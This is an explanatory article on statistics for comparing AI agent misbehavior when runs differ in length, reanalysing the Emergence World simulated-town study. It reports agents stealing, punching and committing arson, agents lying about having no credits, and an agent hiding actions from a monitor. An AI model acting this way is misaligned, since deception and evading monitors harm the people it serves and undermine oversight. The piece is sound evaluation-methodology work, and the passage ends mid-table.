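# Comparing misbehavior rates when AI agent runs differ in length and survival

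## Counts, rates and probabilities when runs end at different times

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task step by step, for example by reading a file, calling a tool and using the result to choose its next action. Evaluators test whether agents behave safely by giving them tasks and recording what they do. A run is one execution of the agent, from its start to whatever ends it. A harmful action is one that the evaluation's written rules count as misbehavior, such as deleting a database without permission, cheating on a coding exercise or robbing another character in a simulated town. The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same number of runs and count the harmful actions.

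Such a count mixes two things: how readily an agent misbehaves, and how long it was in a position to. The second is exposure, the amount of running during which misbehavior could occur and enter the record, in a stated unit such as steps, actions or days. If one model's agents crash after ten steps and another's keep going for sixty, the first has had a sixth of the opportunity. The quantities obey a simple identity:

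harmful actions per run = harmful actions per step × average steps per run

Medical statisticians know this problem well because patients in a drug trial are observed for different lengths of time. *Statistical issues in the analysis of adverse events in time-to-event data* (Allignol, Beyersmann and Schmoor, 2016) gives the same identity for side effects: the proportion of patients who have one equals the rate of side effects multiplied by the average follow-up time. In many cancer trials, doctors stop recording side effects soon after the disease progresses (Unkel, Amiri and colleagues, 2018, *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events*). Patients on the drug that holds the cancer back for longer are therefore observed for longer and have more side effects recorded, so a plain comparison of proportions can favor the inferior drug.

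A recent navigation test suggests that an AI agent's incident count can depend heavily on exposure. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had eight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, steer an agent through a simulated city where pedestrians and cars kept moving while the model was thinking. For each model, the researchers multiplied average response time by the average number of decisions per run to get a rough measure of exposure while deciding. That product accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collisions per run across the models. This result rests on only eight averages, and bumping into a pedestrian is closer to an accident than to misconduct. But a second experiment, which raised the models' reasoning effort, points the same way. Collisions during the agents' own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during thinking time rose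 from 34.3 to 56.1, so the total rose by about half.

Dividing by exposure can also change a ranking. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) monitored seven control systems for robot arms and counted both the violations of each safety rule and the occasions when it applied, such as the start of a grasp. Collisions and bad contacts were the most frequent kind of violation. But on the more complex of the two test suites, they were only about as likely per occasion as unstable releases, for which the robots had far fewer opportunities. The correction does not always change the result. On the same suite, the more capable systems still tended to commit more violations per occasion, although with five systems the trend was not statistically significant.

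### Two invented models

An example with made-up numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Models A and B each get 100 runs, and the evaluator stops any run that reaches 100 steps. This limit is the budget. At every step, A has a 1% chance of committing its first harmful action and a 9% chance of ending in some other way. For B both chances are 0.5%. The evaluator stops watching a run at its first harmful action. On average the runs then turn out like this:

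| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a harmful action | 10 | 32 |
| Runs that ended in another way first | 90 | 32 |
| Runs still going at step 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Total steps observed | 1,000 | 6,340 |

(B's runs add up to 101 because of rounding, and any real set of 100 runs would vary around these figures.) At any given step, A is twice as likely as B to do harm. The count makes B look three times as dangerous as A because B's runs lasted 63 steps on average and A's lasted 10, which gave B more than six times the exposure.

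### How runs end

To choose a better measure than the count, we need to know why each run ended. Statisticians distinguish runs that stopped before anyone could tell whether the agent would misbehave from runs whose ending settles that question.

Right-censoring means that observation stops before the event has happened, so the evaluator knows only a lower bound on its time. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) formalizes this for agents stopped by a timeout. If T is the step at which the event would occur and C is the cutoff, a run that reaches the cutoff without the event shows only that T is greater than C. A competing event is an ending, such as completion of the task, after which a first harmful action can no longer occur in that run. In *Competing Risks*, Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) explain that a censored case is still at risk after observation stops, while a case that has had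 a competing event is permanently free of the risk. When an agent can misbehave many times in one run, the counterpart of a competing event is a terminal event, which ends the series. The standard example is an agent's death in a simulated town.

| How the run ends | For a first harmful action | For repeated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Competing event | Terminal event |
| Refusal or safe stop | Competing event | Terminal event |
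| Bankruptcy or death in a simulation | Competing event | Terminal event |
| Crash that the agent caused | Competing event | Terminal event |
| Crash of the test equipment | Right-censoring | Right-censoring |
| Shutdown by a monitor | Competing event if the monitor is part of the system under test, otherwise censoring | Terminal event or censoring, by the same rule |
| Exhausted budget | Right-censoring | Right-censoring |

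The categories can overlap. In Xu and colleagues' simulated city, hitting a vehicle counted as a safety event and also ended the run immediately.

The usual methods for censored data assume that the runs cut off were no more and no less likely to misbehave next than comparable runs that continued. A budget fixed in advance normally satisfies this assumption. Most violations come from crashes and monitors. For example, a monitor that stops a run because it looks about to go wrong causes dependent censoring, which means that the timing of the cutoff is related to how likely the run was to misbehave next.

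In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent finished 163 runs, the step limit stopped 145, and 192 broke off because the software could not parse the agent's output. The researchers treated the 145 as ordinary censoring but left out the 192, because malformed output is the agent's own doing and is plausibly correlated with failing the task. They studied task success, but the same reasoning applies to misbehavior. An evaluator also should not simply keep the finished runs. Those averaged 9.9 steps, against 30 for the runs that hit the limit, so analyzing them alone would discard most of the exposure.

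*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives the fullest list of endings for agent safety. A run can end in authorized completion, in a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human), or in an action with effects outside the permitted scope. A monitor with the power to terminate runs adds a fourth ending, and a run that outlasts its budget is censored. Bouke also notes that a monitor that only watches does not change how runs end, although an agent that hides its actions from the monitor will lower the recorded count, and that the log will contain no safe stop if the test software ignores an agent's attempt to stop.

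Medical writers have long disagreed about whether a competing event is a kind of censoring. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) argue in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that it depends on the question, because an event censors only if it leaves the outcome of interest unknown. Suppose a run crashes at step 12 with a clean record. If an evaluator wants to know whether the run contained a harmful action, the answer is no, and the crash censors nothing. The crash is censoring if the evaluator wants to know whether the run would have contained a harmful action had it not crashed, since that remains unknown. The same logic applies to the budget. B's 37 unfinished runs are censored if the question is when B would eventually misbehave, but they are complete data if the question is whether B misbehaves within 100 steps.

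### Counts, shares and rates

Here n is the number of runs, a is the number of runs with at least one harmful action, and m is the total number of harmful actions across all runs.

The **raw count**, m, measures how much harm the test produced but not how much opportunity there was for it. In the example, m equals a because observation stops at the first harmful action. If the agents carried on after each harmful action with unchanged chances, 100 runs would produce about 11 harmful actions from A and 39 from B.

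The **share of runs with at least one harmful action** is a/n. In the observed runs, it is 10% for A and 32% for B. This measure counts a run with one harmful action the same as a run with fifty. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses it by labeling a run unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion. Actions that the agent only proposed or that the system blocked do not count, and runs with no identified violation but an unresolved judgment are excluded from the denominator.

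If every run either ends on its own or reaches the same budget, the share is a sound estimate of the probability of harm within that budget. It fails when budgets differ. Suppose the evaluator had given half of B's runs only 20 steps. About 16 of the 50 long runs would contain a harmful action, as would 4 or 5 of the 50 short ones. The share would drop from 32% to 20% even though B had not changed.

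The **exposure-adjusted rate** divides harmful actions by total exposure. It comes in two versions:

rate of first events = a / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

rate of all events = m / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Here tᵢ is the number of steps in run i up to its first harmful action, or up to its end if there was none, and uᵢ is the full length of the run. The first rate measures how often agents that have not yet taken a harmful action take one, per step, and the second measures how many harmful actions occur per step overall. In the example, the first rate is 10/1,000 = 0.01 for A and 32/6,340 ≈ 0.005 for B. If the agents continue after a harmful action, A takes 11 harmful actions in about 1,110 steps and B takes 39 in about 7,880, so the second rate is also about 0.01 for A and 0.005 for B.

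The two rates agree only because the example assumes that one harmful action makes the next neither more nor less likely. Allignol and colleagues stress that the all-events rate depends on this assumption, and they cite earlier critics who called events per person-year a "dubious concept". An agent that finds a way to cheat may well use it at every later step. The first-event rate will then be low and the all-events rate high, so a reader needs both. Death or bankruptcy can also cut a series of harmful actions short.

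A rate is not a probability. Unkel and colleagues note that its value depends on the unit of time, so switching from days to decades can make it larger than one. B's rate of 0.005 per step, for example, is also 5 per thousand steps. Dividing by opportunities doesn't produce a probability either, because a violation can occur more than once per opportunity. In the robot data of Huang and colleagues, one kind of violation occurred between 1.15 and 1.96 times per triggering occasion.

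Rates from short runs are also imprecise. A's rate is based on about 10 events and B's on about 32, so the usual 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from just under 1 to about 4. An evaluator could not quite rule out that A and B are equally prone to harm per step. The difference between the shares, 10% and 32%, would be well beyond chance. The comparison that accounts for exposure is therefore statistically weaker, because A's runs ended too soon to yield much information.

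### From hazards to probabilities

The **hazard** at step t is the probability that a run has its first harmful action at that step, given that it is still going and has a clean record so far. It measures how dangerous the next step is. Let r_t be the number of runs still going with a clean record at the start of step t, d_t the number that have their first harmful action at that step, and c_t the number that end in another way at that step. Then:

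estimated hazard at step t = d_t / r_t

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same definition for language-model agents. It models the chance that an agent gives in at each step, given that it has held out until then. The first-event rate is a weighted average of these per-step hazards. It describes every step equally well only if the hazard is constant, and whether it is constant for AI agents is disputed.

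A model's hazard doesn't depend only on its propensity to misbehave, for two reasons. The first is that the environment matters. In Bouke's framework, the hazard of an out-of-scope effect is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt multiplied by the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. A model in a permissive sandbox can therefore have a higher hazard than a more reckless model in a strict one. The second reason, from Young and colleagues, is that the runs still going at step 50 are a selected group, and the selection may differ between models. If some tasks provoke misbehavior much more than others, runs on those tasks drop out early and runs on milder tasks remain. Statisticians call such unobserved differences in proneness frailty. Because of frailty, two models can have different hazards late in a run merely because different runs survived that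 long.

A hazard describes a single step, but most readers want the probability over a whole run. There are two standard ways to calculate that probability from the hazards.

**One minus Kaplan–Meier** multiplies together the chances of getting through each step without harm, and subtracts the product from one:

1 − KM(K) = 1 − (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × … × (1 − d_K/r_K)

It treats every other ending as censoring. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the usual interpretation as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other types of event do not exist. For agents, it estimates the share of runs that would contain a harmful action by step K if nothing else could end them. With the example's constant hazards, at K = 100 it is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% for A and 1 − 0.995^100 = 39% for B.

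**Cumulative incidence** is the probability that a run has had its first harmful action by step K, allowing for runs that end in other ways first. It is the chance of harm in a run as runs actually go. The standard estimate is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Let S(t) be the estimated probability that a run is still going with a clean record after step t, with S(0) = 1:

S(t) = (1 − (d₁ + c₁)/r₁) × … × (1 − (d_t + c_t)/r_t)

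F(K) = S(0) × d₁/r₁ + S(1) × d₂/r₂ + … + S(K − 1) × d_K/r_K

Each term is the chance of reaching a step multiplied by the hazard at that step. For A, all 100 runs reach the first step, where one does harm and nine end for other reasons. Only 90 runs reach the second step, so the expected number of first harmful actions is 0.9 there, 0.81 at the third, and so on, and the total levels off at 10. One minus Kaplan–Meier uses the same hazards but differs from the second step onward, because it also applies the 1% hazard to the nine runs that have already ended, as though they were still going.

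When the hazards are constant the sum has a closed form, which Bouke gives for agents. With e the hazard of a first harmful action and h the total hazard of all endings, harmful or not:

F(K) = (e/h) [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are harmful, and the bracket is the probability that the run has ended by step K. For A, their product is (0.01/0.10) × (1 − 0.9^100), or 10%. For B, it is (0.005/0.01) × (1 − 0.99^100), or 32%. Medical papers treat time as continuous, so they use a nearly identical formula with an exponential in place of the power.

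In this example the Aalen–Johansen estimate equals the share of runs, but it becomes useful when runs are cut off at different points. Allignol and colleagues demonstrate this on 200 cancer patients followed for a full two years. In that time 54 had the side effect being studied and 48 died without it, so the true proportion was 27%. The statisticians then cut each patient's record short at a random point between 6 and 24 months. The shortened records showed only 46 of the side effects, so the simple proportion fell to 23%, while the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 26%. For the B runs with mixed budgets of 20 and 100 steps, the Aalen–Johansen estimate would likewise be higher than the share of runs, at about 32% compared with 20%.

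A common error is to read one minus Kaplan–Meier as the actual chance of harm, which it overestimates. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the excess, as a fraction of the Kaplan–Meier figure, equals the probability that another ending would have come first, among the cases that would otherwise have had the event by then. This fraction is 84% for A and 20% for B. The inflation is worst for the model whose runs most often end early, so the error can reverse a ranking as well as raise both numbers.

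A's 63% also has a practical problem, because it assumes that A's hazard would stay at 1% through step 100. With a 10% chance of ending at every step, the longest of A's 100 runs will typically stop at around step 50, so there are no data on what A does at step 80. An evaluator working from real logs would have to stop the Kaplan–Meier curve far before step 100.

Cumulative incidence can also be misread. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that one minus the cumulative incidence includes cases in which another event happened first, so it is not the probability of having no event at all. The 90% of A's runs without harm all ended early. Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* that the Aalen–Johansen curve describes a whole population and makes no prediction for an individual case. B's 32% is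 an average over the evaluator's chosen mix of tasks, and it may not be right for any one of them.

### Why the question has to come first

These are the figures for the two models side by side:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, counting the first in each run | 10 | 32 | B |
| Share of runs with a harmful action | 10% | 32% | B |
| First harmful actions per 100 steps | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
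| Hazard at each step | 1% | 0.5% | A |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier at step 100 | 63% | 39% | A |
| Cumulative incidence at step 100 | 10% | 32% | B |

These numbers are all correct, but they estimate different things. The exact quantity a comparison aims to estimate, including how it treats runs that end early, is called its estimand. An operator who gives the agent one task at a time, under the same 100-step limit, and wants to know how likely a task is to involve harm should use the cumulative incidence and prefer A. A company that keeps its agents working around the clock and starts a new run whenever one ends should use the rate and prefer B, because in 10,000 steps of work A would commit about 100 first harmful actions and B about 50.

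A developer who is about to fix whatever ends A's runs so early has a third interest, the risk of misbehavior with the other endings removed. One minus Kaplan–Meier is meant to estimate this risk, but it is correct only if the fix would leave A's hazard unchanged and if the runs that used to end early were no different from the rest. Young and colleagues add that the removal must be something a person could carry out. In their example, discharge is a competing event for infection during a hospital stay, and it makes little sense to imagine a hospital that never discharges anyone, even patients who have recovered. Similarly, an agent that no longer crashes is easier to imagine than one that never completes its task.

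The ranking of the two models by cumulative incidence depends on the step budget. Up to step 18, A has the higher probability of having done harm, because its hazard is higher and B's longer-lasting runs have not yet made up the difference. From step 19 on, B has the higher probability. With no limit, A would level off at 10% and B at 50%. Bouke inverts the formula to find the longest budget that keeps the probability of harm within a given tolerance. For a tolerance of 10%, B could have 22 steps and A could run indefinitely. This calculation holds only if the hazards do not depend on the budget, but an agent that knows how many steps it has left may behave differently near the end.

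The ratio between the two hazards isn't enough to determine the probability of harm either. In another of Bouke's examples, harmful actions and completions are equally likely at each step, and the budget is 10 steps. If both hazards are 1%, the probability of harm is 9.2%. If both are 10%, it is 44.6%. Unkel and colleagues construct a medical version of the A and B puzzle, in which a drug halves the hazard of a side effect and cuts the hazard of the competing event to a quarter. Patients on the drug have a lower risk of the side effect on any given day, but the proportion who eventually have it rises from one half to two thirds because fewer of them have the competing event first.

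Young and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with an extreme case, a hypothetical prostate cancer treatment that instantly kills every patient by heart disease. Nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so it looks protective when measured by cumulative incidence. Their real data, from a trial of high-dose estrogen, show a milder form of this pattern. Of the 125 treated patients, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 patients on placebo. Each group had 89 deaths in total. Similarly, an AI agent that always breaks down on its first step would look perfectly safe.

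Young and colleagues suggest reporting the effect on the competing event alongside the effect on the event of interest. For the invented models, the probability of ending in some other way first is 90% for A and 32% for B. The meaning of this difference depends on what those endings were. If they were crashes, A's low probability of harm mostly reflects how often it crashes. If they were completed tasks, A commits one harmful action for every nine tasks it finishes, while B commits one for every task it finishes.

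## Simulated towns in which whole populations died

In May 2026 the American company Emergence AI published a comparison of four AI models, two of which lost all their agents long before the test was due to end. The test used Emergence World, a simulated town that runs around the clock. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town with ten agents in each. Every copy had the same map, rules, starting resources, set of more than 120 tools and ten roles, such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. In four of the towns, one model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had a mix of all four. The researchers planned to run every town for 15 days.

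An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the agents voted to remove it. Energy fell constantly, and recharging cost credits, the town's currency. Each agent began with three credits and could win more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on the awards. Agents could also steal, and one theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits. A proposal to remove an agent passed if 70% of the agents supported it.

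The researchers counted any successful punch, theft or act of arson as a crime, but not failed attempts. Both the rules and the tool descriptions prohibited all three. But the instructions were not entirely consistent, because they listed punching as one way for an agent to restore its "influence", one of four needs it had to look after, and then added that violence was criminal. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

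Each town is a single run with ten agents in it. The 15 days are its budget, and extinction is a terminal event.

### The published counts and the headlines

Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World* reports that the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes. All ten were alive at the end, and their crime count was still rising. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, by which time they were all dead. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two, but neglected their own survival and all died within seven days. The Claude agents committed none and all survived.

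Ranked by number of crimes, Gemini did worst by a wide margin, followed by Grok, GPT-5-mini and Claude. Most journalists did not emphasize this ranking. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, mentioned Gemini's 683 crimes only in the body of the article, while the headline named Claude the safest model and singled out Grok for 180 crimes and extinction. Felton, in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*, also put Grok's crime spree in the headline. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), credited both Claude and Gemini with maintaining order, which makes sense for a town with 683 crimes only if order means that nobody died.

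These reports mostly combined crime and extinction into a single verdict. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* came closer to correcting for how long each town ran. It ranked Grok last and noted that the Grok town's 183 crimes took place in only four days, while the Gemini town ran for fifteen. It also suggested that GPT-5-mini's crime total might be so low because all the agents died.

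### Crimes per agent-day and per action

To make Gizmodo's point precise, we need a unit of exposure. We could use agent-days (one agent alive for one day) or actions (one call to a tool), for which Akkil and colleagues report crime rates. We calculated the agent-days below from the published run lengths, and the number of actions by dividing the number of crimes by the crime rate per action.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
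|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 683 | 183 | 2 | 0 |
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Length of the run | 15 days | about 4 days | up to 7 days | 15 days |
| Agent-days | 150 | at most 40 | at most 70 | 150 |
| Crimes per agent-day | 4.55 | at least 4.58 | at least 0.03 | 0 |
| Crimes per 100 actions | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Implied number of actions | 12,900 | 4,000 | 500 | – |

Grok's rate per agent-day is a minimum because any agent that died before the last one contributed less than four days. Gemini's total was 3.7 times Grok's, but their rates per agent-day are nearly equal, with Grok's slightly higher. Per action, Gemini's rate is about 15% higher. The order changes because Grok's agents took about 100 actions per agent-day, or more if some died early, while Gemini's took about 86.

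Calendar time doesn't help much here, though it is the easiest unit to obtain. Dividing by the planned 15 days gives 46 crimes a day for the Gemini town and 12 for the Grok town, which ranks them the same way as their total crimes. Dividing by the days on which anyone was alive gives about 46 for both, which is better but treats a day with one survivor as equal to a day with ten.

Dividing by agent-days solves this problem and suits an operator who has to decide how many agents to run and for how long, but it ignores how active each agent is. The rate per action is closer to what most people mean by a model's propensity to misbehave, because it measures how often the model commits a crime when it chooses an action. But most tools are harmless. Agents used them to look around, save memories and write diaries, and they were instructed to end every turn with a call that reported their mood.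 A model that writes more diary entries will therefore have a lower crime rate per action even if it commits just as many crimes.

A fourth option is to count opportunities, as Huang and colleagues did for robot arms. An agent can punch or rob another only when they are close together, so the relevant exposure for those crimes is time spent near a possible victim. Akkil and colleagues do not report this time. Counting it would matter most in a dying town, where survivors have fewer and fewer neighbors to rob.

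Gemini's agents committed about 340 times as many crimes as GPT-5-mini's, which is roughly the product of three differences. Gemini's agents survived longer, which gave them about twice as many agent-days (150 against at most 70). They also took about 12 times as many actions per agent-day, and about 13 times as large a share of those actions were crimes. Inactivity therefore explains a good part of GPT-5-mini's low total, but not all of it. At Gemini's rate per action, GPT-5-mini's 500 actions would have included about 26 crimes instead of two. Because two crimes are so few, the usual 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's rate is wide, from about 0.05% to 1.4%, but even the top of it is well below the rates of Gemini and Grok.

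GPT-5-mini's agents did so little that they committed few crimes and died, which ended the run. Their low crime count is therefore a poor reason to deploy the model. Their crime rate per action may also not carry over to a version active enough to stay alive, because it was measured on agents that were doing almost nothing.

### How reliable the denominators are

The difference between 4.55 and 4.58 is less than 1%, and neither the denominators nor the crime counts are anywhere near that precise.

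The sources describe the length of the runs differently. Akkil and colleagues' daily series of rule violations, described below, covers 17 calendar dates, from March 29 to April 14. The company's blog post says the Claude population survived "through day 16", and Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, gives the length as just over two weeks. If the Gemini town ran for 17 full days, its agents had 170 agent-days and their rate falls to 4.0.

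The same series has entries for Grok on six dates, so the town may have lasted somewhat longer than four days. Six full days with all ten agents alive would lower Grok's rate to 3.1, but that is unrealistically low because the first date was only a partial day. The first punch came at 18:25, within hours of the start. Even so, a run of four and a half days would lower Grok's rate to 4.1 and reverse the order of the two models. Early deaths would raise the rate again. An evaluator needs each agent's time of death to settle which model's rate is higher.

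The counts are uncertain too. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) reports 204 crimes for Grok instead of 183, a difference of 11%. For the mixed-model town, the blog post gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Differing definitions of crime may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper limits crimes to punches, thefts and arson, but the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists intimidation under the same indicator, and the paper's tally for one agent includes an act of intimidation. ThePrint's figure could also come from another run. If the paper's rates per action are based on a different count from the blog's, the numbers of actions in the table are also wrong.

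We could answer most of these questions from the logs. Akkil and colleagues say they release them, but in June 2026 the GitHub page still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon". Until someone recounts the crimes and agent-days from the logs, we can say only that Grok and Gemini agents committed crimes at broadly similar rates, between four and five per agent-day on the most likely assumptions.

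### Cumulative counts and rates over time

Akkil and colleagues reported cumulative counts to keep bursts, plateaus and steady accumulation visible, because a single average rate would hide them. A curve of the rate over time also shows these features, often more clearly.

The daily series can be used to test this. It comes from a language-model classifier (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read all 70,489 logged actions in the five towns and flagged those that seemed to break a rule. Its flags are much broader than the crime count. They include failed attempts, deception, and diary or memory entries in which an agent only mentions an earlier crime, so they are more useful for timing than for totals.

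The classifier flagged 14 and 15 actions on the Gemini town's first two dates. It flagged 103 on April 6 and 105 on April 7, only 43 the next day, then 104, and 124 on the last date. These bursts would be obvious in a plot of the daily rate, but they are slight changes of slope in a cumulative plot, and Akkil and colleagues describe the cumulative curve of Gemini's crimes as nearly linear. A plateau is just as easy to see in a daily rate, because the rate drops to around zero. Dividing the rate by the number of agents still alive can also distinguish a town whose agents have stopped offending from one whose offenders are dead, whereas a cumulative curve is flat in both cases.

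The cumulative curve does let a reader compare two towns at the same age, but the endpoints are not comparable when one town stopped at day 4 and the other at day 15. Through April 3, the date of the last Grok entry, the classifier had flagged 414 actions in the Grok town and 195 in the Gemini town. It over-counted more for Grok, with 2.3 flags for every published crime against 1.5 for Gemini. If those ratios held throughout, the Gemini agents had committed about 130 crimes by the time the Grok agents had committed 183 and died. This rough estimate suggests that Grok was the more dangerous model while both towns were populated.

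The average rates don't show this because Gemini's rate rose over time. Its flags averaged about 33 a day over the first six dates, 70 over the next five and 79 over the last six. An exposure-adjusted rate corrects for the amount of exposure but not for when it happened. Dividing 683 crimes by 150 agent-days therefore averages a calmer first week with a more violent second one, and the Grok town never had a second week.

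According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities and behaviors. The Gemini series fits this explanation, but the Grok series does not, because the fighting started on the first evening and daily flags peaked on the third date.

We can't estimate how many crimes the Grok agents would have committed in 15 days without specifying how their deaths would have been prevented. Young and colleagues raised the same objection to removing competing events. At a constant 183 crimes every four days, the agents would have reached 686, almost exactly Gemini's total, but this assumes that someone could have kept them alive without changing anything else. Free energy, the obvious way to do so, would also have removed a motive for theft, because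 agents needed credits to recharge. The crimes may also have contributed to the deaths, since a robbed agent had less to recharge with.

### What a count of zero can support

The Claude agents' rate is zero in any unit, so the choice of denominator seems not to matter for them. In fact it determines how much the zero is worth. Suppose every action has the same probability p of being a crime, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no crimes in n actions is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

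(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that if an event never occurs in n opportunities, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The same rule works for time, so Claude's 150 agent-days without a crime give an upper limit of 3/150, or one crime per 50 agent-days, which is less than a two-hundredth of Gemini's rate. If Claude's agents had died out after 40 agent-days, as Grok's did, the limit would have been almost four times as high. If GPT-5-mini's agents had committed no crimes in their 500 actions, the upper limit would have been 0.6% per action, which is higher than their actual rate.

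The number of actions in Claude's town is harder to estimate. One of the ten agents, the risk researcher, took 1,826 actions. If the other nine were equally active, the town had about 18,000. Subtracting the estimates for the other towns from the total of 70,489 instead leaves about 36,000. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on Claude's crime rate between one in 12,000 actions and one in 6,000.

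These limits assume that actions are independent, which is plainly false in such a town. In the Grok town, one agent punched another at 18:25 and the victim hit back within the same minute. About an hour later a third agent robbed the one who had hit back, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. Because crimes provoke more crimes, a town where nobody commits the first one may have none for weeks. Most of its 18,000 or more peaceful actions then add little evidence about what the same agents would do after a provocation. In the mixed-model town, one of the two Claude agents committed three offenses. The pair took 8,168 actions between them, so their combined rate is above the limit calculated from the all-Claude town, which applies only to Claude agents living with other Claude agents.

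In the worst case, where a town's history depends on a few early accidents, the right n is the number of towns. With one crime-free town, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the share of Claude towns that would have at least one crime. Five crime-free towns would lower the limit to 45%, and it would take 29 to get it below 10%. The right n probably lies well between the number of towns and the number of actions used in the rule of three, but we can't tell where from one town.

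The zero also covers only three kinds of crime. The rules prohibited deception as well, and Akkil and colleagues measured it separately by checking the classifier's flags against the record of credits and other logged facts. They confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically an agent told its neighbors that it had no credits left and would shut down, when it still had some. They set aside 11 further flags because the agents were spreading false claims as part of declared experiments. They confirmed five deceptions in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town.

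But this comparison has the same defect as the crime count, except that here it makes the model whose agents lived longest look worse. Claude's 18 deceptions over 150 agent-days come to 0.12 per agent-day, and Grok's four over at most 40 agent-days come to at least 0.10. So Claude's agents were deceptive about as often as Grok's, and both were deceptive more often than Gemini's, at 0.03. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until April 7, when the Grok agents had been dead for four days.

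The deceptions were also clustered. An agent that tells the same lie to five neighbors gets five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. For this reason they recommend comparing deception by the rate per action rather than the raw count. That rate adjusts for how many actions the agents took, but one lie told to five neighbors still counts as five events.

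### One town per model

Clustering also makes the crime comparison less certain. If all 866 crimes in the Gemini and Grok towns were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Gemini's rate per action to Grok's would be 0.98–1.36. Even on this generous assumption, the 15% gap could be due to chance. If the crimes came in fights of four, there would be a quarter as many independent events, and the interval would widen to 0.83–1.60.

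Neither interval measures how much one Grok town differs from the next. The ten agents in a town are not ten separate tests, because they rob and punish each other, read the same billboard and lose the same buildings to arson. Statisticians would call the town the unit of replication, meaning the smallest thing that has to be repeated to get a new independent observation. The published comparison has one town per model, so the sample size for each model is one, no matter how many actions the log contains.

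Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run per town. They write that the specific numbers varied but the general outcome for each model was consistent. If the Claude towns were peaceful every time and the Grok towns always collapsed, this is good evidence that the largest contrasts are real. It helps little in comparing Gemini with Grok, where the ranking depends on differences of a few percent. To judge that ranking, readers would need the number of crimes and agent-days in every run, including those the researchers did not pick as representative. With even four or five towns per model, an evaluator could calculate a rate for each town and see whether the two models' rates overlap.

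The researchers make no statistical claims about model rankings and say they designed the study to show what the platform can reveal. They also warn against judging a society by any single indicator. Their scorecard of eleven indicators lists survival next to crime, so readers can see that two of the low crime counts come from towns where everyone died. But they are less cautious when they define the crime indicator, saying that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity of the model rather than the environment. One town per model is too little evidence for that claim, and the claim is weaker still because the count depends on how long the agents lived.

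The models also differed in ways unrelated to their values. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions to keep the cost of 15 days manageable, and the Grok version did not reason before acting. Newer models have since superseded all four. Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a version of Grok 4.2 that does reason, but these are no longer their developers' newest models either.

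## The mixed-model town whose crime count stopped rising

The fifth of Emergence AI's towns mixed four models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast ran three agents each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini ran two each. Crimes there rose quickly and then stopped, which happened in none of the single-model towns. In their paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had become saturated or that the population had developed some internal restraint. But in their blog post, they report that the count rose steeply through April 8 and then leveled off at 352, "when 7 of the agents died".

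The crime curve would flatten whether the offenders had reformed or died. Which one happened matters for the paper's main argument, because Akkil and colleagues call the curve's shape the "empirical anchor" for normative drift, their term for the idea that agents take on the norms of the population around them.

### Two agents and nine-tenths of the crimes

The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, 115 fewer than the blog post's total. We estimated the last column below, mostly by dividing each agent's crimes by its crime rate.

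| Agent | Model | Crimes | Share of its actions | Approximate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% | 1,460 |
| Mira | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% | 3,290 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 9 | 1.4% | 640 |
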